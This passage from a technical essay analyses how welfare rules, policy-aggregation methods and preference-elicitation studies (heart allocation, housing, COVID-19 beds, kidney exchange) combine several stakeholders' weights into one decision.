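The same problem arises with policies. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a taxi that has time for three rides in one neighbourhood, two in another, or one in each. The outcome vectors are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). No weights rank (1, 1) first, but Nash welfare does. The taxi's policy must also depend on the rides it has already given, because after serving the first neighbourhood it should move to the second.

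### What randomising changes

If the panel can randomise, both members expect more from the coin toss than from G. Equal weights support the coin toss, meaning that no achievable outcome scores higher under them. A, C and the coin toss all score 5, and G scores 4.

In general, this follows from the geometry of the achievable outcome vectors, which form a convex set when mixing is allowed. Suppose x* is in this set and no achievable outcome is better on every objective. The vectors that are better than x* on every objective form a second convex set that doesn't overlap the first, so a flat boundary through x* separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to this boundary gives weights under which no achievable outcome scores higher than x*. None of these weights can be negative, because some of the better vectors would then score less than x* and lie on the wrong side of the boundary.

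The same argument applied to the members' utilities shows that the supporting weights can be a non-negative combination of the members' own, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Without mixing, the argument fails because the achievable set is three separate points and G lies below the line from A to C. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves the equivalent result for decision processes, that linear weights can reach every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives at once, provided policies can randomise. Weights can miss some of these policies when only deterministic ones are allowed.

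However, the weights that support an outcome may also support others. With equal weights, A, C and every mixture of them tie, so a program could return A and leave one member with a utility of 1. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that a weighted sum always has an optimum at a corner of the achievable set, whereas the optimum of a nonlinear rule may lie inside a face. The panel would have to specify the mixture as well as the weights.

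The coin toss is also fair only in expectation. Once the coin lands, one member has 9 and the other has 1, so the worst-off member always does worse than under G. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) suggests applying the welfare rule to expected totals when a policy will run many times, and to the result of each run when a single run matters most. A panel choosing the site of one hospital might therefore prefer G to the coin toss, and again no weights would select G. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2022) take the second approach and aim for high expected Nash welfare, computed from the result of each run. In their experiments, a method designed for that goal did better than both linear weights and mixtures of policies that were each optimal for some linear weights.

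### The weights implied by Nash and worst-off rules

When mixing is allowed and the rule uses expected utilities, we can calculate the weights that Nash welfare implies. Maximising the product of utilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, Σᵢ log(wᵢ·x). Let x* be the best achievable outcome and y any other. If the panel moves a small fraction h of the way from x* to y, the sum changes by approximately

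h × Σᵢ wᵢ·(y − x*) / (wᵢ·x*).

This change cannot be positive, because x* is already the best. So if we define

v = Σᵢ wᵢ / (wᵢ·x*),

then v·y ≤ v·x* for every achievable y. Rescaled to sum to 1, v is the implied weight vector. Each member's multiplier is 1 divided by the utility they receive, so someone who receives half as much counts twice as much.

In the running panel of three, Nash welfare chooses B, which gives the members utilities of 6.2, 6.55 and 6.9. Their multipliers are nearly equal, so the implied t is 0.54, close to the mean of 0.55. Doubling all of one member's weights would double the product of utilities for every outcome and leave the choice unchanged. Nash welfare therefore doesn't depend on the length of each member's weight vector, as averaging does.

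The implied weights depend on the available options, though. With A, C and their mixtures, the two-member panel chooses the even mixture, and the implied t is 0.5. If an option at (20, 0) becomes available, maximizing Nash welfare selects it with probability 0.61 and C otherwise, which gives the members 4.7 and 11.4. The implied t falls to 1/3, although neither member's preferences have changed. If the panel had kept the old weight of 0.5, the new option would have scored 10 and C 5, so the program would have chosen the new option outright, and the member at 0.1 would have received 2 instead of 4.7.

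Nash welfare ranks two outcomes the same way whatever else is available, so the panel can keep using the rule. It should store each member's weights separately and recalculate the implied weights whenever the options change. It also needs to check that mixing is allowed. If mixing isn't allowed, applying the formula to G still gives t = 0.5, but A and C both beat G under that weight.

The worst-off rule implies weights in a similar way. The lowest utility in a panel equals the smallest weighted average of its members' utilities, over all non-negative multipliers that sum to 1, because the smallest average puts all the weight on the worst-off member. The rule therefore solves

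max over x, min over multipliers a of Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢ·x).

When mixing is allowed, swapping the maximum and the minimum doesn't change the value. The implied weights are then the combination of the members' weights that minimises the best achievable score. With (20, 0) and C available, and weight t on the first member, the best score is the larger of 20t and 10 − 10t, which is lowest at t = 1/3, where it equals 6.67. The rule gives both members 6.67 by choosing (20, 0) with probability 1/3 and C otherwise. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this approach to train policies, optimising the weights and the value of the policy together.

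Nash welfare and the worst-off rule both imply t = 1/3 here, but they choose the new option with different probabilities, so the weights alone do not show which rule was used. Unlike Nash welfare, the worst-off rule depends on how the analyst normalises each member's weights. Doubling a member's weights makes that member look better off, and so less in need of help.

### Ranking policies by volume

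Voting rules avoid this problem because they use only rankings, but a decision process has too many policies to list. The number of deterministic policies alone grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) instead represent each policy by its visit frequencies, as Regan and Boutilier do. The possible frequency vectors form a convex, flat-sided set called the state-action occupancy polytope. A member's utility is linear on this set, so the policies the member likes no better than a given one lie on one side of a flat cut through it.

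The fraction of the polytope's volume on that side replaces the policy's rank. We can call this fraction the policy's percentile for that member. It is the probability that the member likes the policy at least as much as one drawn at random from the polytope. Multiplying a member's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the percentile unchanged.

In the running panel, which has a single state and the actions A, B and C, the polytope is a triangle of probabilities. The three members' percentiles are 0, 49 and 100 for A; 70, 100 and 74 for B; and 100, 0 and 0 for C. B has the highest total. Mixing about 2% of C into B raises the lowest percentile from 70 to 71.

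Alamdari and colleagues adapt several rules to percentiles. The computation times below assume that an analyst can estimate volumes, for which fast approximate methods exist.

| Rule | Policy chosen | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto core | One that no coalition can block | Polynomial time |
| Max quantile | Highest minimum percentile across members | Polynomial time |
| Approval | At or above a set percentile for the most members | Polynomial time up to the 37th percentile, NP-hard above 87.5 |
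| Plurality | Optimal for the most members | NP-hard, even to approximate well |
| Borda | Highest total percentile | Unknown in general |

Under the veto core, a group of members can veto a share of the policies equal to its share of the panel. For instance, 60% of the members can block a policy if they all prefer the same 40% of policies to it. To find a policy that no group can block, the algorithm lets each of the n members in turn remove their least favourite remaining policies, up to about 1/n of the original volume. It then picks the remaining policy with the highest total utility.

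The max-quantile rule has a more concrete guarantee, because some policy is always at or above the 36th percentile for every member, however many members there are and however much they disagree. The proof uses the policy at the polytope's centre of gravity. By Grünbaum's theorem, any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 36.8%, on each side. That policy doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so the algorithm searches for the highest percentile it can guarantee, solving a linear program at each step.

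No higher percentile can be guaranteed in every case. If there are many actions and each member objects to a different one, any policy leaves someone near or below the 37th percentile. The paper's proof instead has each member want a different action, which would allow a guarantee of up to about 63%. Reversing the rewards corrects the proof. A policy at or above percentile q for everyone also achieves at least q% of the highest possible Borda score, because no member can contribute more than 100 to the score.

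Alamdari and colleagues use mixed-integer programs for the approval and Borda rules. The approval program needs only one yes-or-no variable per member, so it is practical despite the hardness result.

Percentiles depend on how an analyst lists the actions, a weakness the researchers do not discuss. If A appears twice under different names, the polytope gains a dimension and more of its volume lies near A. B's percentile rises from 70 to 91 for member 1 and falls from 74 to 54 for member 3, so the max-quantile rule starts mixing in A instead of C. Measuring volume over the achievable outcome vectors would remove the effect of exact copies.

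### The warehouse experiments

Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules in a simulation with five warehouses. An inspector can monitor only one warehouse at a time, and an unmonitored warehouse can become risky and then have an incident. In one scenario, five members each care about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten members each care about a random selection of warehouses.

The table shows averages over ten simulated cases, with each member's utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A lower Gini index means less inequality, and a higher Nash welfare is better.

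| Rule | Gini, five members | Nash, five members | Gini, ten members | Nash, ten members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Total utility | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Approval, 80th percentile | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, 90th percentile | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

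Max quantile produced the most equal results, but with ten members its Nash welfare was lower than that of the Borda and approval rules. Equality alone does not justify choosing a rule, because Hall and colleagues show that the Gini index can favour an outcome that is worse for everyone.

The comparison also puts the first two rules at a disadvantage. The researchers multiplied each member's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of members, then applied these rules without rescaling the rewards. The experiment therefore shows that arbitrary scales can distort a total or a minimum, but the researchers did not test the simple remedy of rescaling everyone's rewards first.

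The simulation had 243 states and six actions. With ten members, each rule took less than ten minutes to run. Estimating the percentiles took longer because it required sampling 500,000 random policies, but 20 parallel processes finished in under two hours. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of members, states or actions will require better algorithms.

### Guarantees when the weights are only estimates

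Alamdari and colleagues assume that the analyst knows each member's rewards exactly. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, estimate rewards from comparisons and record which party (a person or a stakeholder group) gave each answer. They assume that each party's reward is linear in d known features and that the parties' weight vectors all lie in a shared subspace of r < d dimensions. Each party's answers then help identify that subspace, while each party keeps its own weights.

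The method fits Bradley–Terry models to all the parties' answers together and works out a range of plausible weights for each party. It then chooses a policy by maximin rather than minimax regret, scoring every policy under the least favourable weights in those ranges and picking the one with the highest score.

With M parties and n comparisons from each, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

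C* × √[(r² + d r² log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n],

with probability at least 1 − δ. C* is large if the comparisons say little about the features that matter for the best policy. The same formula applies whether the goal is average utility, Nash welfare or the worst-off party's utility. In each case, four times as many comparisons halve the bound. More parties also shrink the middle term, because they share the cost of finding the common space.

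The three goals may still differ in difficulty. C* depends on which policy is best under the chosen rule, so the same data may suit one rule better than another. The shortfalls also measure different things, since a loss of 0.1 in average utility could fall entirely on one party.

For Nash welfare, Zhong and colleagues also prove that the chosen policy is nearly Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative could give one party a large percentage gain without making someone else worse off. This gain is at most M times the bound on the shortfall, so the limit becomes looser as parties are added. A similar argument works for average utility, because a gain of g for one party, with no losses for the others, raises the average by g/M. The argument doesn't work for the worst-off rule, which ignores gains to anyone who is not the worst off.

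All these guarantees compare the chosen policy with the best deterministic one. If A, C and G were the only policies, the guarantee for the worst-off rule would compare the chosen policy with G, which scores 4, rather than with the coin toss, which scores 5.

Nash welfare also needs a zero point, which comparisons do not determine. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to every reward to keep them all positive, and acknowledge that its size can affect which policy is best. Adding 4 to every utility in the example changes A's product to 5 × 13 = 65 and G's to 8 × 8 = 64, so the rule switches from G to A or C, even though each person's comparisons between options stay the same. Adding the same constant for everyone does not change which option the average-utility or worst-off rule selects.

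Zhong and colleagues simulated 24 parties in three groups with different preferences. Their method came closer to the best Nash welfare than estimating each party's weights separately did. Two pooled models, one of which gave each party equal weight, fell well short even with up to 3,000 comparisons from the parties that answered least. They built the simulation around persistent disagreement, so it favours methods that keep the parties separate.

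### Minimum standards in place of weights

A panel could instead let each member set a minimum standard and look for a lottery over the options that meets every standard. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) gives algorithms that find such a lottery or prove that none exists. Each stakeholder only has to say whether a proposed lottery is acceptable. In the running panel, the earlier mixture of B and C guarantees all three members at least 6.36, and no lottery can guarantee them more. If each member insisted on 6.5, no lottery would satisfy everyone.

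Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, look for the lottery that the fewest stakeholders reject. For the running panel, B leaves only member 1 below 6.5. Their own example is a chatbot with two versions. The strict one gives harmful replies to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests, while the lenient one has rates of 1% and 2%. Sending two-thirds of conversations to the strict version satisfies a safety team that allows 0.5% harmful replies and a hospital that allows 9% refusals. If a regulator allows only 0.3% harmful replies, no split satisfies all three, because the regulator's limit requires the strict version to handle at least 87.5% of conversations and the hospital's allows at most 70%.

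Counting rejections ignores how far people fall below their standards. Suppose both members of the two-member panel require 5.5. Choosing A gives them 1 and 9, and choosing A with probability 0.5625 and C otherwise gives them 4.5 and 5.5. Each lottery gets one rejection, so the rule treats them as equally good. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) minimises a combined measure of how far a lottery lies outside each stakeholder's acceptable range, but proves that even unlimited accept-or-reject questions cannot always determine these distances. Teh and Goldberg prefer to count rejections because a small combined shortfall could still leave many people just below their standards.

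Even when the analyst knows every standard, finding the best lottery is hard if there are many options. Teh and Goldberg prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the smallest possible number of rejections in every case. For any fixed number of options, an exact method runs in polynomial time.

In a large population, the analyst can question a random sample and choose the lottery that the fewest people in the sample reject. The sample size needed for a given percentage error does not depend on the size of the population. The guarantee is very cautious, however. With three options, it requires a sample of about 285,000 people to keep the extra rejections within 10% of the population with 95% confidence. In simulations with 500 stakeholders and three options, a sample of 120 led to extra rejections from less than 2% of the population on average.

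Choosing whom to ask by a fixed rule gives no such protection. Teh and Goldberg prove that if there are at least three options and a deterministic method questions only K of n stakeholders, it can produce n − K more rejections than necessary. In their proof, the people questioned accept any mixture of the first two options, while everyone else accepts only one of the two. The answers from those questioned don't show which one, so the method can pick a lottery that everyone it left out rejects, even though a lottery acceptable to all exists. A panel of 12 can avoid this by asking every member.

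## What studies with real respondents have found

Zilberstein and colleagues elicited reward weights from real people and used the average weights to design a simulated policy for allocating donor hearts. They chose the questions with their hybrid of cutting planes and sieving instead of minimax regret because they wanted weights that would stay useful as the available policies changed.

### Weights for heart transplants

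In each question, respondents compared two hypothetical results for the whole US heart allocation system, measured on six objectives. The table shows each objective's range, a sample question, and the resulting weights.

| Objective | Range | Option A | Option B | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5–22 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 50–100% | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
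| Patients transplanted within a year of listing | 40–100% | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged communities | 20–80% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 20–80% | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0–1,000 | 854 | 805 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Biologically disadvantaged patients are hard to match because they have blood type O or high levels of antibodies against donor tissue. The interface also converted the percentages into yearly totals, so participants could see that option B meant 692 fewer deaths and 95 fewer transplants a year. They could choose A, B or "too close to call".

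The researchers shared the survey with members of academic communities, and 26 people completed it. They answered between 17 and 74 questions each, 39.8 on average, before the algorithm had estimated their weights to within 0.05. Another 22 people stopped early, after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers removed them from the study.

The results therefore leave out almost half of the people who started. The 26 who finished were also an unusual group. Fourteen had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger and 15 lived in the Northeast. Zilberstein and colleagues compare the sample size to the number of large US transplant centres, but they do not report whether any respondents had experience of transplantation.

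A group-regret calculation could have included the 22 people who dropped out. Someone who stops after eight questions still has a feasible region, though a larger one than after 40. The analyst could then have checked whether the missing answers might change the group's choice.

### Predicting further answers

After the elicitation, each participant answered ten more questions, chosen at random, which the researchers used only to test the estimated weights. The weights correctly predicted 75.8% of these answers. An answer of "too close to call" counted as correctly predicted only if the two predicted utilities were identical, which hardly ever happens. Without the 12 "too close to call" answers, accuracy was 80.0%.

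Individual scores had a standard deviation of 16.3 percentage points. Each person was scored on ten questions, so chance alone would produce about 13.5 points, and the variation is only weak evidence that a linear model suits some people better than others.

Accuracy rises to 93.6% for strict preferences if the researchers allow a margin of 0.1 in utility, but any question whose predicted utilities differ by less than 0.1 then counts as correct whichever option the participant picks. For someone with the mean weights, B in the sample question is better than A by only about 0.08. If that person chose A, with 692 more deaths a year, the prediction would still count as correct.

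About two-thirds of the wrong predictions of strict preferences were on questions with a predicted difference below 0.1. Slips by participants and small errors in the weights would both produce this pattern. The researchers do not report repeating any questions, so it is unclear how often participants would have contradicted themselves.

Zilberstein and colleagues also tested linearity by asking language models to predict the answers of the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices in writing. A language model could detect a preference that no weighted sum can express, such as a minimum acceptable survival rate. The linear weights predicted 82.3% of these participants' answers. The best of three language models predicted 73.1% from the earlier answers and explanations, and 79.2% when it also received the linear weights.

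The test provides no evidence that a more flexible model would do better, but it covers only 130 answers. The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers, and a better language model or fuller explanations might close it.

### What the averages hide

The weights on biologically disadvantaged patients average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since weights can't be negative, a spread this large means most people were below the average and a few were far above it. Three people at 0.54 and 23 at 0.04 would produce these figures, and so would seven people at 0.36 and 19 at zero.

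In either case, some participants cared a great deal about this objective. The average squared weight is about 0.16² + 0.10², or 0.036, and it can't exceed the average weight times the largest weight, so at least one person must have had a weight of about a third or more.

These differences would matter in a decision. Under the mean weights, one extra life year per donor heart is worth a 13-percentage-point increase in the transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients, compared with only 3.5 points for someone who weights the two objectives equally.

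The mean is also sensitive to who took part. If three people were at 0.54 and 23 at 0.04, leaving out those three would reduce the mean from 0.10 to 0.04. Even if the 26 had been a random sample of a larger population, the uncertainty in the mean would be about 0.06 in either direction. The median would be 0.04 or zero in the two patterns above, so using it instead would remove nearly all or all of the minority's influence.

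Publishing every participant's weights anonymously would show which pattern is real and let other researchers test how much the result depends on the aggregation rule. Zilberstein and colleagues describe the mean as one of many possible rules and suggest that future work could use rules that account for fairness or strategic answers.

The paper is not entirely clear about which vectors the researchers averaged. The main text reports weights that sum to 1, while an appendix defines the average using vectors of length 1, which gives more influence to people who spread their weight evenly. The reported policy scores help narrow this down. Applying the mean weights in the table to each policy's results reproduces three of the four scores to three decimal places, and the current policy's score to within 0.001, if distance is entered as negative miles divided by 1,000. The researchers therefore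 scored the policies with the weights in the table.

The standard deviation beside each mean suggests that these are averages of individual weights that already summed to 1. But the researchers could also have averaged the length-1 vectors and rescaled the result to sum to 1. We would need the individual weights to tell which they did.

### The policy built from the averaged weights

Zilberstein and colleagues used the average to train an allocation policy on data from January to March 2019. They calculated the best allocation with full knowledge of which donors and patients would arrive, then trained a neural network to imitate it without that knowledge. They tested the policy in a simulation of April to December 2019 and compared it with the current US policy, with a greedy policy that always picks the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years, and with the best allocation in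 hindsight.

| | Current | Greedy | Optimised | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplanted within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
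| Miles per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility under the averaged weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of hindsight utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy achieved 0.95 of the hindsight utility, compared with 0.66 for the current policy. These ratios depend on where each scale starts. If survival were measured from 80% instead of 50%, with each percentage point worth the same as before, every policy's utility would fall by 0.168. The ranking would stay the same, but the ratios would become 0.92 and 0.47.

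The optimised policy closes 84% of the gap between the current policy and the hindsight optimum, and the greedy policy closes 77%. These shares do not depend on the starting point. About nine-tenths of the optimised policy's improvement over the current one comes from life years, which the greedy policy improves even more. Considering the other five objectives therefore added only 0.011 to the score. It did help biologically disadvantaged patients, whose transplant rate falls under the greedy policy but rises under the optimised one.

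The gain in life years is also an estimate, because the simulation has to predict how long each patient would live with and without a given heart. A policy that selects patients using similar predictions will tend to look better in the simulation than in practice.

One-year survival has the second-largest weight but hardly affects the comparison, because all four policies have rates between 87.3% and 87.6%. Participants considered rates between 50% and 100%. Asking about this wide range helps estimate reusable weights, but an analyst who only had to choose among these four policies could have skipped most of those questions. The current policy's 4.53 life years is slightly below the range participants saw, so scoring it requires assuming that their preferences stay linear outside that range.

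The 0.95 compares the policy with the best policy for the averaged weights, not with the best policy for each participant. A participant who put a weight of 0.5 on biologically disadvantaged patients might have preferred a very different policy. The researchers did not optimise policies for individual participants, so their results can't show how much anyone lost from the compromise.

The comparison with the current policy is less sensitive to averaging. The optimised policy is better on every objective except distance. To prefer the current policy, a participant would have to weight distance more than 2.7 times as heavily as life years on the study's scales. This is probably rare, since the mean weights were 0.04 for distance and 0.37 for life years. If the simulation is accurate, nearly all the participants would prefer the optimised policy.

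### Housing policies with simulated respondents

Vayanos and colleagues applied minimax-regret questions to housing for homeless people in Los Angeles. Their data covered 22,165 single adults from 16 regional housing systems and included each person's answers to a vulnerability survey, the help they received and whether they were still housed a year later.

They used these records to design 25 possible policies, each a short decision tree that assigns people to long-term supported housing, short-term rental assistance or services without housing. Each policy had 17 attributes. One measured how many people would still be housed after a year, two measured how easy the policy was to understand, and the other 14 were about fairness across race, gender and age.

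Some of the fairness attributes recorded the result for the worst-off racial, gender or age group. Adding this lowest result as an objective with its own weight lets a linear model express special concern for whichever group does worst, which a weighted sum of the groups' results can't do.

The researchers discussed the problem with officials at the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, who told them the existing system did not match the agency's objectives. They then drew 50 random weight vectors and simulated the answers instead of eliciting the officials' preferences. Without errors in the answers, the adaptive method always recommended the simulated respondent's favourite policy after seven questions. With errors, it recommended one of the respondent's top six.

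The simulation shows that the method can handle a realistic list of policies, but it does not show that officials could answer the questions reliably or that they agree with one another. It may also have been easier than a real application, because the researchers designed each policy to be the best for a randomly drawn weight vector and then drew the respondents' weights from the same set of vectors.

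### COVID-19 policies and online workers

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* reports a study that put questions from the same family of methods to real people. The study used the maximin version, so it did not test questions chosen by minimax regret.

The options were 25 simulated policies for giving critical care beds to COVID-19 patients, based on British data from April to July 2020. Each had 16 attributes, including total life years saved and each of six age groups' chances of surviving and of getting a bed. The researchers asked participants to imagine working at a hospital in May 2020. Each person answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones, then chose between the policies that the two sets of answers led to.

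The researchers recruited 250 people and kept 193 after removing repeat attempts, careless answers and very fast responses. In the final comparison, 94 people preferred the policy based on adaptive questions, 61 preferred the one based on random questions, and 38 were indifferent, some because the two policies were identical. The researchers report a 21% advantage for adaptive questions, which is the difference between 60.6% and 39.4% of the people with a preference. The difference is statistically significant, but the test can't show whether either policy was a person's favourite among all 25.

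Of the 193 participants, 128 (66%) gave a sequence of answers to the adaptive questions that nobody else gave. Mistakes can produce unique sequences too, but they probably don't explain this many. If everyone had the same weights and answered wrongly 10% of the time, only about 15% of the sequences would be unique. The error rate would have to be about a third for mistakes alone to explain the result.

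The researchers designed the study to recommend a policy to each person and did not combine the answers into a collective choice. The participants would also have been hard to treat as representatives of hospitals or patients. About half said they worked in healthcare, but 78% were under 40, and participants took only 6.5 minutes on average to complete the questionnaire.

Real respondents also can't wait long for each question. To make the adaptive questions appear immediately, the researchers calculated the next question in advance for every possible sequence of up to nine answers, which meant solving more than 29,000 optimisation problems. This works for one person at a time, but there would be far too many sequences if each question depended on the answers of a whole panel. If the question strategy doesn't use minimax regret, Regan and Boutilier suggest saving time by calculating minimax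 regret only after every few questions, to decide whether to stop.

### Studies that combined people's answers

Anyone could take part in OPTN's public weighting exercise for heart allocation, so it may have attracted people with unusually strong views. Different groups among the 702 respondents agreed in their rankings, but this doesn't show how much individuals disagreed.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align With Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants compared every pair of patient profiles, so the study didn't need a strategy for choosing questions. The researchers fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all the answers and used the scores to choose between sets of transplants that would help the same number of patients. Because the model pooled everyone's answers, two profiles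 could receive similar scores even if participants had strong but opposite preferences between them.

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with a charity that delivers donated food to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences, and keeping these models separate left disagreements visible. For each donation, every person's model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings.

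Respondents in all three studies answered questions about attributes or individual decisions, so the studies do not show how people would trade one result of the whole system against another. The table compares how the studies treated disagreement.

| Study | Evidence of disagreement | How answers were combined | Questions chosen by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart outcomes, Zilberstein and colleagues | Standard deviation of each weight | Mean of individual weights | No |
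| COVID-19 policies | Number of different answer sequences | Not combined | No |
| OPTN's public exercise | Differences between groups' rankings | Analytic hierarchy process | No |
| Kidney patients, Freedman and colleagues | Split answers to the same question | One Bradley–Terry model | No |
| Food donations, *WeBuildAI* | Differences between individual models | Borda count | No |

### Regret-chosen questions with real people

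Researchers have tested minimax-regret questions on real people, but only one person at a time. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* describes an experiment by Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) in which 40 people used a regret-based system to choose among 100 apartments. The system asked them to compare apartments and choose between guaranteed outcomes and gambles. Participants also went through the whole list and stated their preferences, then compared the apartments that had done well by either method. This tested the recommendations against participants' own judgments, not only the system's estimate of their utility.

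In *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025), 30 people, mostly university students, tested a method for recommending items with many attributes. Five participants asked for recommendations without answering any questions, and the others skipped some. Most participants preferred the new method's recommendations to those of an older method that did not allow skipping. This suggests that a panel's interface should let members skip questions. A skipped question leaves that member's feasible region unchanged, and the group's max regret then shows whether the missing answer matters.

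Regret-chosen questions may also be easier to answer. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020), simulated users compared paths for a robot. In one driving task, they had a 96% chance of answering correctly when questions were chosen by regret, and 92% when they were chosen to reduce uncertainty about the weights. The regret-based method selects pairs in which a wrong choice would lead to high regret, so the two paths tend to differ greatly. In the heart study, by contrast, the cutting-plane questions compared outcomes that were equally good under the current estimate.

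This advantage depends on how people make mistakes. The simulated users were more likely to be wrong when the paths were similar, but real people may also misread a question or struggle with an unfamiliar trade-off. The heart study's participants had to consider six objectives at once, so a comparison may still have been hard even when the options differed greatly in total utility.

None of these studies put regret-based questions to a real panel and combined the members' answers into one decision. The heart study comes closest to the panel problem because it estimated each person's weights and averaged them, but it used a different questioning method. The apartment experiment used regret-based questions, but each participant chose only for themselves.
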